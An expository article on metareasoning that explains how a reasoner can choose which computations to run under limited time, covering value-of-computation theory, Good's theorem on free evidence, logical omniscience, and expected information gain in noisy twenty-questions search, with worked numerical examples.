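# Choosing which computations to perform on a limited budget

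## Why a reasoner must choose what to compute

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. People and computer programs both need it because what they already know supports far more inferences than they have the time or computing power to draw. Research in statistics, economics, computer science and psychology has produced two main ways of ranking the possible next steps. One scores a computation by how much the reasoner can expect it to improve the final decision, minus a penalty for the time and computing power it uses. The other treats inquiry as a game of twenty questions and scores each question by how much uncertainty its answer will remove on average.

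Suppose a program has a photograph in memory and must find a target in it, such as a glove on a cluttered floor. A four-by-four grid divides the photograph into 16 cells, and exactly one contains the target. The program can run two kinds of test. A region test measures something crude, such as average colour, over a block of cells and returns yes or no for the whole block. It is fast but can be wrong. A cell test compares a single cell with a stored model of the target. It takes ten times as long as a region test but determines conclusively whether the target is in that cell.

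The program could run the cell test on all 16 cells. It would find the target, but every test after the successful one would be wasted. If it instead tests the cells in order and stops as soon as it knows the answer, it needs about 8.4 cell tests on average. Four region tests would be enough if they never erred and each covered half of the cells that could still contain the target, and they would take about a twentieth of the time.

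Outside toy examples, a reasoner often cannot try every option. Horvitz's 1987 workshop paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, gives the example of medical diagnosis. Calculating the exact probabilities is often an NP-hard problem, one of a class for which nobody knows a fast general method, and delay harms the patient. Horvitz argued that a rough approximation can be worth more than the exact answer in such cases.

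Logic doesn't determine which valid step a reasoner should take next. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) quotes Alan Turing's 1950 remark that a logical system permits a very large number of valid steps at every stage. Turing wrote that choosing well among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

Icard ran a simulation in which agents faced randomly generated decisions with payoffs between 0 and 100. Before deciding, an agent could draw random samples from its own model of the situation, and each sample lowered its score by 1.5 points on average. Over 100,000 runs, agents that always drew two or three samples averaged 67.4 points. Agents that always drew one averaged 65.6, and those that always drew nine averaged only 61.1, although nine samples give a better estimate than two. The best agent first checked how many points each sample would take away and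 drew more when the deduction was small. It averaged 68.5, even after losing points for the check. That is only about one point better than the best fixed number of samples, in a toy problem with a hand-made rule, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere. The loss from always drawing nine samples instead of two or three was about six points, which is harder to dismiss.

### Uncertain with all the data in hand

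Every pixel is in the program's memory, and the pixels and the stored model of the target already determine which cell is the right one. The program is uncertain only because it has not yet computed what its data imply.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, saw this as a problem for his own theory. Icard quotes Savage's 1967 example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Anyone who knows the definition of π has, in a sense, all the information needed to determine the digit. Savage's postulates require people to act on every logical implication of what they know, so the bettor would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage thought this wasteful, but he suspected that changing the theory to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

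Icard distinguishes the problem of describing a mind that knows the premises but not the conclusion from the problem of judging whether a stretch of thinking is worth the time and effort, and argues that a theory can solve the second without solving the first. That seems right for practical purposes, but applying probability to unfinished reasoning means extending the standard theory. Its axioms assign probability 1 to any logical consequence of what one knows, so they forbid a bettor from giving each possible digit a probability of one in ten, even though doing so is sensible.

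The extension requires distinguishing observations from computations. An observation brings in new data from outside the reasoner, as when the program takes a second photograph. A computation changes what the reasoner believes without changing the outside world or bringing in new data from it, as when the program runs a test on the photograph it already has.

The same mathematics covers computations and laboratory measurements, because in both cases the reasoner does not know the result beforehand. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) defines a computation as a random variable, meaning a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. Its value is the result that the computation would return. Once the computation has run, the result counts as evidence, just as a laboratory reading would, even though the answer already existed. Similarly, a coin that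 has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, but a bettor who cannot see it still does well to treat the chance as even.

Computation still differs from observation in some ways. If the photograph is too dark to show the target, no computation on it will help, and the program needs a new observation. Repeating a noisy measurement can average out the noise, but running the same fixed test twice on the same pixels returns the same answer, including any error. Hay and colleagues also compare simulating an action with trying it. Trying a bad action has bad consequences, but a game program that simulates a terrible move loses only time, and the time a simulation takes usually doesn't depend on how good the action is.

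### Belief, decision and uncertainty in numbers

The theory represents beliefs as probabilities, meaning degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Before any test, the program has no reason to favour one cell over another, so it assigns each a probability of 1/16.

Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities after a result:

P(cell | result) = P(result | cell) × P(cell) / P(result)

The bar means "given". Suppose the program runs a region test on the eight cells in the left half of the photograph, and the test returns yes. The test is right nine times in ten wherever the target is, and the probability of a yes before running it was 1/2. The probability of each cell on the left therefore rises to 0.9 × 1/16 ÷ 1/2 = 0.1125, and that of each cell on the right falls to 0.1 × 1/16 ÷ 1/2 = 0.0125. The left half now has 90% of the probability. If the test were error-free, each cell on the left would have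 probability 1/8 and each cell on the right would have probability 0.

If the test had returned no, the two figures would have been swapped. Yes and no were equally likely, so the average of the two possible later beliefs about any cell is (0.1125 + 0.0125) / 2 = 0.0625, which is 1/16 again. Icard states that the average of the possible later beliefs should equal the current belief if the method is to work for thinking as well as for experiments. A reasoner can expect its beliefs to change but cannot predict the direction. If either result would raise the program's confidence in the left half, that confidence should already have been higher.

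Beliefs alone do not determine what to do, so the theory adds utility, a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the program must send a robot arm to one cell, and the utility is 1 for the right cell and 0 for any other. Without a test, every choice has an expected utility of 1/16. An error-free test of the left half leaves eight cells with either result, which raises the expected utility to 1/8. The increase of 1/16 is the test's value of information, before any deduction for running it.

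Entropy measures the uncertainty itself, whatever the reasoner plans to do. If the cells have probabilities p₁ to p₁₆, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₁₆ log₂ p₁₆)

where a cell with probability 0 adds nothing. When n cells are equally likely and the rest are out, this comes to log₂ n, the number of times one would have to halve n to get down to a single cell. The program starts at log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability. An error-free test of half the cells always leaves eight, or 3 bits, so it gains 1 bit.

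A cell test does much worse at this stage. With probability 1/16 it finds the target and entropy falls to 0. With probability 15/16 it leaves fifteen cells, and entropy falls only to log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits. The average entropy after the test is 15/16 × 3.91 ≈ 3.66 bits, for a gain of about 0.34 bits. The table compares several possible first tests.

| First test | Average entropy afterwards (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance of then picking the right cell |
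|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Half the cells, error-free | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Four cells, error-free | 3.19 | 0.81 | 0.125 |
| Half the cells, wrong one time in ten | 3.47 | 0.53 | 0.1125 |
| One cell, error-free | 3.66 | 0.34 | 0.125 |

The last column shows that the cell test and the error-free test of half the cells both double the chance of success, even though the cell test gains only a third as much information. With the cell test, the program has a 1/16 chance of finding the target outright. Otherwise it guesses among the other fifteen cells, which adds 15/16 × 1/15 = 1/16. Information and reward differ because bits measure any narrowing of the possibilities, even if the program still cannot tell the remaining cells apart, while the reward depends only on whether the one cell it picks is the target.

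The program has to recompute these scores after each result, because they depend on how likely each cell is. Once it has narrowed the search to eight equally likely cells, testing one of them gains 0.54 bits. If it gives one cell a probability of one half, testing that cell gains a full bit.

### Where the ideas came from

Herbert Simon gave the problem its modern form in the 1950s, under the name "bounded rationality". Icard summarizes the reasoner's task, as Simon set it, as making a best guess within limits of memory, time and processing. Much of the work that followed looked for "satisficing" methods, simple procedures that settle for a good enough answer. Horvitz later objected that such methods can do far worse than a more careful analysis, and that the shortfall matters most when the stakes are high.

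The two measures came out of the study of experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's work on communication to score experiments by how much the experimenter would learn about an unknown quantity, given their prior beliefs. Lindley meant the measure for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Ronald Howard, in his information value theory of 1966, instead asked how much a decision maker should pay for a piece of information, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes it. Icard traces parts of the idea to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to Savage in 1954, and notes that Ruslan Stratonovich developed it independently in the Soviet Union.

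In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Icard lists exceptions. In a game, for instance, a player can lose by learning something if the opponents know that the player has learned it. But information is seldom free, and thinking always takes time. Good applied the same analysis to thinking, and used the term "dynamic probabilities" for degrees of belief that change through reflection alone. According to Hay and colleagues, Good proposed in 1968 to use this analysis to control a chess program's search, and J. E. Matheson independently made the general point in the same year. Good later used the term "Type II" rational for an agent that optimally solves the problem of what to compute before it acts.

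Working systems came two decades later. Horvitz, whose principal adviser at Stanford was Howard, built a program called Protos for urgent medical decisions. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) describes how Protos tracked the progress of its calculations to find the best time to stop and act, and reports that spending some of the scarce computing time on deciding when to stop could be worthwhile. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, from the same project, defined an "expected value of computation" for comparing methods of inference.

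In the same years, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the choice of what to compute as a sequence of decisions and explicitly modeled what each computation might return. They used this approach to control search in the board game Othello, with results that Hay and colleagues call encouraging. Their rule, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates, is to pick the computation expected to improve the decision most after subtracting a penalty for computing, and to act once no computation is expected to give a net improvement.

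## What a computation is worth

A program must choose between a safe act, worth 0, and a risky act, worth +10 if a certain condition holds and −10 if it doesn't. The program assigns the condition a probability of 0.4, so the expected utility of the risky act is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. If it had to decide immediately, it would choose the safe act.

Suppose a slow computation would establish for certain whether the condition holds. With probability 0.4 it holds, and the program will take the risky act and get 10. With probability 0.6 it doesn't, and the program will take the safe act and get 0. The average is 4, compared with 0 if the program takes the safe act without computing. The slow computation therefore has a gross value of 4, and is worth running if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than 4.

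A fast computation gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the condition holds. It returns "holds" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the condition then has a probability of 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73, so the risky act has an expected value of about 4.55 and the program chooses it. If the computation returns "does not hold", the probability falls to about 0.14 and the program chooses the safe act. The gross value of the fast computation is 0.44 × 4.55 ≈ 2, so it is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

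| Cost of slow | Cost of fast | Net value of slow | Net value of fast | Best choice if only one can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Slow |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Fast |
| 4.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | Fast |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Neither |

If a computation is right with probability q, and q is at least 0.6, its gross value here is 10 × (q − 0.6). At q = 0.6 the value is zero, because a result of "holds" would raise the probability of the condition from 0.4 to only 0.5, which makes the risky act worth exactly as much as the safe one. The computation would still provide information, so information gain is an imperfect substitute for the value of a computation.

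### Russell and Wefald's definition

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, measured the value of a search step in the same units of utility as the value of an action in the world. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarizes the general definition from their later book. Call the act that currently looks best α, and the act that will look best after computation S α_S. The net value of S is

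V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|)

where U is the utility of an act, |S| is the time that S takes and TC is the cost of that time. The first two terms make up the gross value. The reasoner does not know beforehand which act α_S will turn out to be, so it takes the expected value over the possible results.

The reasoner has to judge both acts by the beliefs it will have after the computation. Suppose it currently favours the risky act, expecting 6 from it, and a computation lowers that estimate to 3. If the safe act is still worth 0, the reasoner keeps choosing the risky act, so the gross value of that result is zero. The drop from 6 to 3 corrects an overestimate and is not a loss caused by the computation.

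For a computation that bears on a single rival to the current best act, Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the gross value as an integral:

E[gross value] = ∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over all x greater than α

Here α is the estimated utility of the current best act, x is the new estimate for the rival, and p(x) is how likely that estimate is. The integral counts only results that would raise the rival above the current best act. In the example, the fast computation moves the estimate for the risky act from −2 to either 4.55 or −7.14. Only 4.55 exceeds the safe act's utility of 0, so the integral is 0.44 × (4.55 − 0), which is again 2. When the computation re-estimates the current best act instead, the results that count are those that lower its estimate below the runner-up's.

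A reasoner can therefore sometimes dismiss a computation without estimating anything. In a game tree, which maps the possible moves and replies, the value of a distant position affects the choice of move only if it carries back through every choice the two players would make on the way there. Russell derived tests for positions whose values could not change the choice, and built them into a program for the board game Othello. He compared it with alpha-beta search, a standard method that also skips some irrelevant positions but does not weigh the benefit of examining the others. Against alpha-beta search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games out of eight and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. At two moves deep, the programs won eight games each, and Russell's examined about a fifth as many positions. The sixty-fold reduction in positions examined is a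 stronger result than the six wins, because eight games are weak evidence of which program plays better and Russell had set the penalty for time so that his program would at least match its opponent.

### Horvitz's expected value of computation

Horvitz's group at Stanford arrived at a similar quantity from medical decision making. They started from a "comprehensive" utility, u_c, which scores the whole situation: how good the answer is and what the reasoner has spent in getting it. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defines the expected value of computation (EVC) as the expected change in that score:

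EVC(r′) = Σ p(v′ | r′) u_c(v′, r′) − u_c(v, r)

Here v describes the present answer, for instance its accuracy, and r describes the time and memory used so far. The primed symbols describe the same things after further computing, and the sum runs over the answers that the extra resources might produce. If the comprehensive utility is the quality of the answer minus a penalty for the resources used to reach it, the EVC is the gain in quality minus the added penalty, which is Russell and Wefald's net value.

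The two definitions differ when the utility does not split this way. Liu's summary states that Russell and Wefald's formula assumes delay reduces utility by the same amount whichever act the reasoner finally takes. The Stanford group's main example breaks this assumption. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care begins to have trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Every minute of delay makes treatment less useful if she is in respiratory failure, but does no harm if she is not.

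Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, ventilating a patient in failure is worth 60 and leaving her untreated is worth 0, while ventilating a patient who doesn't need it is worth 80 and leaving her alone is worth 100. If p is the probability of failure, ventilating is worth 60p + 80(1 − p) and not ventilating is worth 100(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.25, so the program should recommend ventilation above that probability. If the program computes for so long that ventilating a patient in failure is worth only 20, the threshold rises to 0.5. The delay changes the right recommendation for probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5, and a single deduction for time can't represent that change.

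Horvitz also wanted the score to cover more than speed and accuracy. He worked with intensive-care and tissue-pathology physicians to find out how they traded these against other qualities, such as the clarity of the program's explanation. The broader definition better describes what users want, but somebody has to supply the trade-offs, whereas Russell and Wefald's version needs only a utility for each act and a penalty for time.

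The Stanford group also asked how much it would be worth to finish a calculation instantly. Finishing would reveal the exact probability of failure that the medical model implies, given the patient's symptoms, but not whether she is in failure. Suppose that, partway through, the final figure is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The program's working estimate is the average, 0.2, which is below the original threshold of 0.25, so for now it would advise against treatment, with an expected value of 80. If the calculation finishes at 0.05, the advice stands and is worth 95. If it finishes at 0.35, the program switches to treatment, which is worth 73. The average of these two values is 84, so instant completion is worth 4. Knowing the patient's true condition would be worth 12, and the remaining 8 can come only from new observations.

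If the two possible final figures were 0.16 and 0.24 instead, finishing the computation would be worth nothing, because both are below the threshold. A real program takes time to finish, so the EVC of running it for longer averages over the estimates it might reach in that time and accounts for the harm caused by the delay. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* gives the rule that a program should stop computing and act once the EVC is negative for every further length of time.

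### The metalevel decision process

A single computation rarely settles a question, so a program usually runs one, looks at the result, and decides whether to run another. Russell and Wefald averaged over the sequences of computations that might follow, so the value of a computation depends on what the program will do afterwards. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* defines separate values for the two extremes, a program that can perform no further computations and one that can perform an unlimited number.

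A metalevel decision process covers the cases in between. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, builds one from the following parts:

- A history, h, which lists the computations performed so far and their results.
- The set of computations available at h. Earlier results can open up new ones, as when examining a chess position brings its possible continuations into view.
- The cost τ(c, h) of each computation c, in time or some other resource.
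- A probability for each result that c might return, given the history.
- A "stop" action, after which the reasoner must take the act that looks best.
- The loss from that final act, given how the world really is.

A computation must affect the outcome only through the final decision and the resources it uses. Simulating a chess move meets this condition, but trying a drug on a patient does not, because the trial itself can help or harm the patient. Using the full history as the state keeps everything relevant, but histories grow long. *Learning to select computations* instead uses the reasoner's current beliefs as the state, which is more compact when those beliefs capture everything relevant in the history.

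Write R(h) for the expected loss if the reasoner stops at h and takes the best act it can. Write V(h) for the lowest expected total, loss and computing costs together, that it can achieve from h onwards. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines V(h) in terms of its value one step later:

V(h) = min { R(h), min over c of [ λτ(c, h) + E V(h + result of c) ] }

The outer minimum is the choice between stopping and continuing, and the inner one is the choice of which computation to run next. The factor λ converts time into loss, so λτ(c, h) is the loss from the time c takes. The last term is the expected total loss from then on, where E averages over the results c might return and V is the total loss if the reasoner responds to each result in the best possible way. The net value of c is R(h) minus the quantity in square brackets, and the reasoner should stop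 exactly when no computation has a positive net value.

Applied to the safe and risky acts, the equation gives something that the table above does not show. Let the slow computation cost 2.5 and the fast one 0.5, and let the loss be the amount by which the chosen act falls short of the better one. The choices at the start are as follows:

- **Stop.** The program plays safe and misses a gain of 10 with probability 0.4. The expected loss is 4.
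- **Run the slow computation.** The program pays 2.5 and then chooses correctly, for a total of 2.5.
- **Run the fast computation.** The program pays 0.5. If the result is "does not hold", playing safe has an expected loss of 1.43, and paying 2.5 to be sure would be wasteful. If the result is "holds", taking the risky act at once has an expected loss of 2.73, so it is better to pay 2.5 for the slow computation. The total is 0.5 + 0.56 × 1.43 + 0.44 × 2.5 = 2.4.

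The best plan is to run the fast computation and follow it with the slow one only if the result is "holds". The net value of the fast computation is 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. If the program had scored each computation as if it would have to decide immediately afterwards, it would have given both the same net value, 1.5. This myopic scoring is still common because looking further ahead takes a lot of computation.

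Hay and colleagues state the same model in terms of utility. When the reasoner stops, it receives the expected utility of the act that looks best, minus a fixed amount for each computation. The two versions lead to the same choices because the loss is the utility of the truly best act minus that of the chosen one, and computing doesn't change the utility of the truly best act. Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of computations the best policy runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount subtracted per computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 4 and each computation subtracts 0.5, so the average is at most eight.

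Tuisov proves that when the numbers of steps, computations and results are finite, a reasoner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last possible decision. He adds that solving the equation is usually as hard as solving the original problem. The equation is therefore mainly useful as an ideal to compare with rules that take less computation.

### Why free thinking should not make decisions worse

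The gross values so far have all been zero or more. Good's 1967 theorem on free evidence explains why, and its proof also works for computations. An earlier version of the idea was already known from an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in an article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The argument runs as follows for a computation that costs nothing:

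1. Before computing, the reasoner has a best act, with expected utility m.
2. That act will still be available after the computation, with the same consequences.
3. The reasoner's present estimate of the act equals the average of the estimates it may hold after the computation. Running the computation, ignoring the result and taking the old act therefore has an expected utility of m.
4. After each possible result, the reasoner will take whichever act then has the highest expected utility. By its beliefs at that point, this act is at least as good as the old one.
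5. Averaged over the results, computing and then choosing has an expected utility of at least m.

In symbols, with r for a result and a for an act:

Σ P(r) max over a of E[U(a) | r] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)]

The left side exceeds the right when some possible result would make another act strictly better than the one the reasoner would have chosen without computing. The theorem is about averages, as the reasoner estimates them, so computing can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. With the fast computation above, there is a 12% chance that the program will get a wrong result, take the risky act and lose 10, when it would have taken the safe act without computing.

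The proof fails if the reasoner updates its beliefs incorrectly. Suppose a free computation is right 55% of the time. When it returns "holds", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the condition from 0.4 to only about 0.45, so the program should still choose the safe act. A program that ignored the starting probability would assign the condition a probability of 0.55, take the risky act, and average −0.5 instead of the 0 it would get without the computation.

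A program that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can suffer the same loss if it overestimates how reliable the computation is. Suppose it believes the computation is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 55%. It will take the risky act after every "holds", expecting an average gain of 2, and will again average −0.5. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a free computation is worth running by the program's own estimates.

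It also has to be possible to ignore the result. If a hospital rule required staff to follow the output of the 55% computation, the average loss would again be 0.5, even if everyone knew how unreliable the output was. The computation also must not change the acts or their consequences. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the usual statement of the theorem clearly false because it leaves out such assumptions. Icard notes that some knowledge may be unpleasant in itself. He also cites work on reasoners who represent their beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and would sometimes pay not to receive information.

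Good's proof applies only when the reasoner becomes certain of what it has learned, but a person who does a sum in their head may be unsure afterwards what the answer was. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to reasoners who become more or less confident of something without becoming certain, provided they update by philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, which recalculates their other beliefs in proportion to the shift.

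An accurate model of the computations is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. Programs usually learn from experience how much a given type of computation tends to help. A program with a flawed model loses the guarantee but often keeps most of the benefit. Icard observes that the learned estimates routinely violate the condition in step 3 and sometimes are not even proper probabilities, yet are typically close enough to improve performance. His example is Russell and Wefald's original Othello program, which was thirteen times as efficient as standard search.

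### The objection that there is nothing to learn

Savage's bettor faced what philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience, which is that the standard axioms require certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. This requirement appears to make every computation worthless. If the program's data determine whether the condition holds, an ideal reasoner with those data gives the condition a probability of 0 or 1, never 0.4. It already knows the result of the slow computation, so the computation has a gross value of zero.

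Schwarz raises a difficulty about an agent who can go left, go right, or first calculate which option has the higher expected utility. Suppose she knows her own probabilities and utilities, and knows that calculating would lead her to the better option. In the standard model, she must then already know which option is better, so she can learn nothing by calculating.

The conclusion is wrong about real reasoners. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) considers someone who must determine whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime but has time for only 2²⁰ steps. A right answer is worth 10. If every number in the range is equally likely, always answering "not prime" earns close to 10, because only about one number in 27 is prime. Being told the answer is then worth little. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the best available procedure may earn not much more than 1, and being told the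 answer would then be worth nearly 9. The value of a mathematical fact therefore depends on how well the reasoner could do without it, whereas in the standard model it is always zero.

Good responds with dynamic probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. Before calculating a digit of π, a reasoner can give each possible value a probability of one in ten, then change it to 1 or 0 afterwards. This is simple and gives sensible answers, but it abandons the rule that logical truths always have probability 1. Icard reports that Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the move is unprincipled and breaks the requirement to use all of one's evidence. They prefer to measure how incoherent a set of beliefs is, and show that a reasoner can learn about mathematical truths through numerical calculation without becoming more incoherent.

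Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same 1967 journal issue. His paper is best known for suggesting that a model of a limited reasoner should include impossible worlds, in which some mathematical truths are false. A person who has not worked out a digit of π can then give some probability to worlds in which the digit is 3 and some to worlds in which it is 7. Hacking also argued that the resources used by computation and by empirical inquiry should be treated alike. His example was a scientist who estimates a quantity by random simulation because the exact calculation would take too long. The scientist is surely right to do so. Barton Lipman later developed a full theory based on impossible worlds, in which a single probability model represents all of an agent's uncertainty, including uncertainty about how to reason. The agent must then maximize expected utility over that enormous model,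 and Icard doubts that this avoids the original problem.

Icard sets the problem aside. To judge a reasoner from outside, one needs to know only how it would act now, how it might act after further thinking, and how much the thinking would subtract from the payoff. In his version of Hacking's example, a scientist must tell the authorities whether roads will be icy. An exact calculation and a simulation each subtract 2.5 points. The exact calculation gives the more reliable answer but has a 60% chance of never finishing. The scientist can check in advance whether it will finish, which subtracts 1 point. With Icard's inputs, reporting at once is worth −2.5, attempting the exact calculation −0.4, and running the simulation 1.25. Checking first and then using the better method is worth 2.35. An arithmetic slip makes Icard's printed figures for the simulation and the combined plan lower, but the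 combined plan is best either way.

This calculation does not require an account of logical omniscience, and for designing programs that seems a sufficient reply. It is less complete for a reasoner that must value its own computations. Such a reasoner needs probabilities for what each computation will return, and the results have logical connections that it may not have worked out. Suppose the program runs the fast computation, gets "holds", and then runs a second procedure that is the same test written differently. It will get "holds" again. If it treats the two results as independent, it will put the probability of the condition at 91%, when the correct figure is still 73%. The update is correct given the program's model, but the model is wrong because the program has not deduced, from information it already has, that the two procedures are the same test.

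So the problem of omniscience remains, now as the problem of where to get the probabilities. Russell took his from statistics on past games of Othello, which works when new problems resemble old ones. There is no comparably good source for a new kind of question, and the theory gives no general rule for assigning probabilities to results that logic has already fixed. Davis adds in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that a limited reasoner also has to choose how to represent its uncertainty. For many common problems, even approximating the answer to a fixed accuracy is intractable, and a rule of thumb that uses no probabilities sometimes does better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources.

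## Twenty questions and expected information gain

To score a computation by its effect on a decision, a reasoner needs the probability and utility of every outcome. A player of twenty questions only wants to find out which possibility is true, so the player needs only the probabilities and scores each question by its expected information gain.

### Truthful answers and a free choice of questions

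Suppose that every answer is true and that the player can ask whether the target is in any group of possibilities. If the group has total probability q, the expected information gain is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is the entropy of the answer. A truthful answer depends only on the target, so hearing it reduces the player's uncertainty about the target by this amount on average. The function peaks at 1 bit when q = 1/2, so a question is most informative when it splits the probability evenly. The peak is broad, so a 40–60 split still yields 0.97 bits and a 25–75 split yields 0.81.

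A yes-or-no question gains at most 1 bit on average, so the expected number of questions is at least the starting entropy. To prove this, draw the player's plan as a tree, with a question at each fork and a possibility at the end of each branch. The expected number of questions is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each fork. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) count questions the same way in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*. The expected total information gain is the same sum with each probability multiplied by the gain at that fork, which is at most 1. A plan that always identifies the target must gain all the starting entropy, so it needs at least that many questions on average.

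The two numbers are equal only if every question can split the remaining probability exactly in half. This is possible with sixteen equally likely cells, where four questions find the target. If the target has a 99% chance of being in one place and a 1% chance of being in another, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the player still has to ask one question to be certain.

In 1952 David Huffman published a method that always finds the tree with the fewest questions on average. It builds the tree from the last questions back to the first:

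1. Take the two least likely possibilities and let a single question separate them.
2. Treat the pair as one possibility with their combined probability.
3. Repeat until everything has merged into one.

Huffman's method works because the least likely possibilities belong at the bottom of the tree. If a more likely one were there, swapping it with a less likely one higher up would lower the average number of questions. With Huffman's tree, that average is always less than one question above the entropy.

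A player who always asks the most informative question can do worse than one who follows the best strategy. Suppose the target is in one of five places, A to E, with probabilities of 15/39, 7/39, 6/39, 6/39 and 5/39. The entropy is 2.19 bits.

- **Greedy tree.** The most even first question is whether the target is in A or E, which splits the weights 20 to 19. After a yes, one more question separates A from E. After a no, the player asks about B, and if the answer is no again, a third question separates C from D. A, B and E take two questions each, and C and D take three. The average is 90/39, or about 2.31.
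- **Huffman's tree.** The method merges D with E, then B with C, then the two pairs, and finally adds A. The player therefore asks about A first. After a no, the next question is whether the target is in B or C, and a third question settles which of the remaining two it is. A takes one question and the others take three. The average is 87/39, or about 2.23.

The greedy player's first question gains 0.9995 bits, while the first question in Huffman's tree gains only 0.96. But the greedy question leaves A and E together, and the question that separates them splits the weights 15 to 5, for a gain of 0.81 bits. Every later question in Huffman's tree gains more than 0.99 bits. The one-step score does not measure how evenly later questions can split what is left.

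The greedy tree is still better for a player who has to stop after two questions and wants the lowest entropy at that point. It leaves an average of 0.31 bits of uncertainty, while Huffman's tree leaves 0.61. Huffman's tree is better for a player who will continue until certain.

### Answers that may be wrong

*Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) studies a player who has a fixed number of questions to locate a target point on a line. The player starts with a probability density for the target's position. At each step the player chooses a set A and asks whether it contains the target. Noise may alter the true answer before the player sees it. The reply depends only on the true answer and on chance, so repeating a question can bring a different reply.

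The player updates the density by Bayes' rule after each reply and aims to minimize the expected entropy after the last question.

Let u be the probability, by the player's present beliefs, that A contains the target. The expected information gain of asking about A is

φ(u) = H(reply) − u H(reply if yes) − (1 − u) H(reply if no)

The first term is the player's uncertainty about the reply, and the other two subtract the part that comes from noise. The gain depends on how much probability A contains but not on where A is or how the player's beliefs are spread out. The largest value of φ is the channel capacity, C, which in Shannon's theory is the most information a noisy line can carry per use. We write u* for the value of u that achieves it.

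Jedynak and colleagues prove that a player who maximizes the gain at every step also does best over the whole game. The proof works backwards from the end:

1. With one question left, the best choice is a set with probability u*. It lowers the expected entropy from H to H − C.
2. Suppose that with n questions left, the best possible play lowers the expected entropy by nC, whatever the player's beliefs are.
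3. With n + 1 questions left, the next question leads to some new set of beliefs, and the n questions after it will lower the expected entropy by nC from there. That amount is the same for every choice of next question, so the player should simply choose the one that lowers the expected entropy most now. By step 1, that question achieves a reduction of C, for a total of (n + 1)C.

Step 2 fails for the five places because the first question affects how much the later ones can gain. On a continuous line, the player can always find a set with a probability of exactly u*, so no earlier question can reduce what a later one can gain.

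If replies are wrong 10% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, u* is 1/2 and the capacity is 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes nearly half the information because the player can't tell which replies are wrong. The table applies the formulas of Jedynak and colleagues to several kinds of noise.

| Noise | Best probability for the set, u* | Gain per question, C (bits) |
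|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| One reply in ten goes missing | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| One reply in ten is wrong | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Two replies in ten are wrong | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Half of all true yeses come back as no, but a true no is always reported correctly | 0.4 | 0.32 |

In the last row, a question about a slightly smaller set does best, but only by a little, since an even split would still gain 0.31 bits.

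If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, twenty well-chosen questions gain about 10.6 bits, which narrows a uniform interval by an effective factor of about 1,570. Twenty truthful answers would narrow it by a factor of about a million. Repeating a question to check the answer is inefficient, because asking about the same half three times gains 0.86 bits in total, while three different questions, each chosen to split the current probability evenly, gain 1.59 bits.

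### Two ways to play the noisy game

Michael Horstein proposed probabilistic bisection in 1963. The player may ask only whether the target is to the left of some point, and always chooses the median of the current beliefs, so each side has half the probability. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one reply in ten is wrong. The player first asks whether the target is to the left of 0.5. If the reply is "yes", the left half has 90% of the probability, and the median moves to about 0.28. If the next reply is "no", the median moves back up to about 0.40. The player never rules out any part of the line, so later replies can correct an early error.

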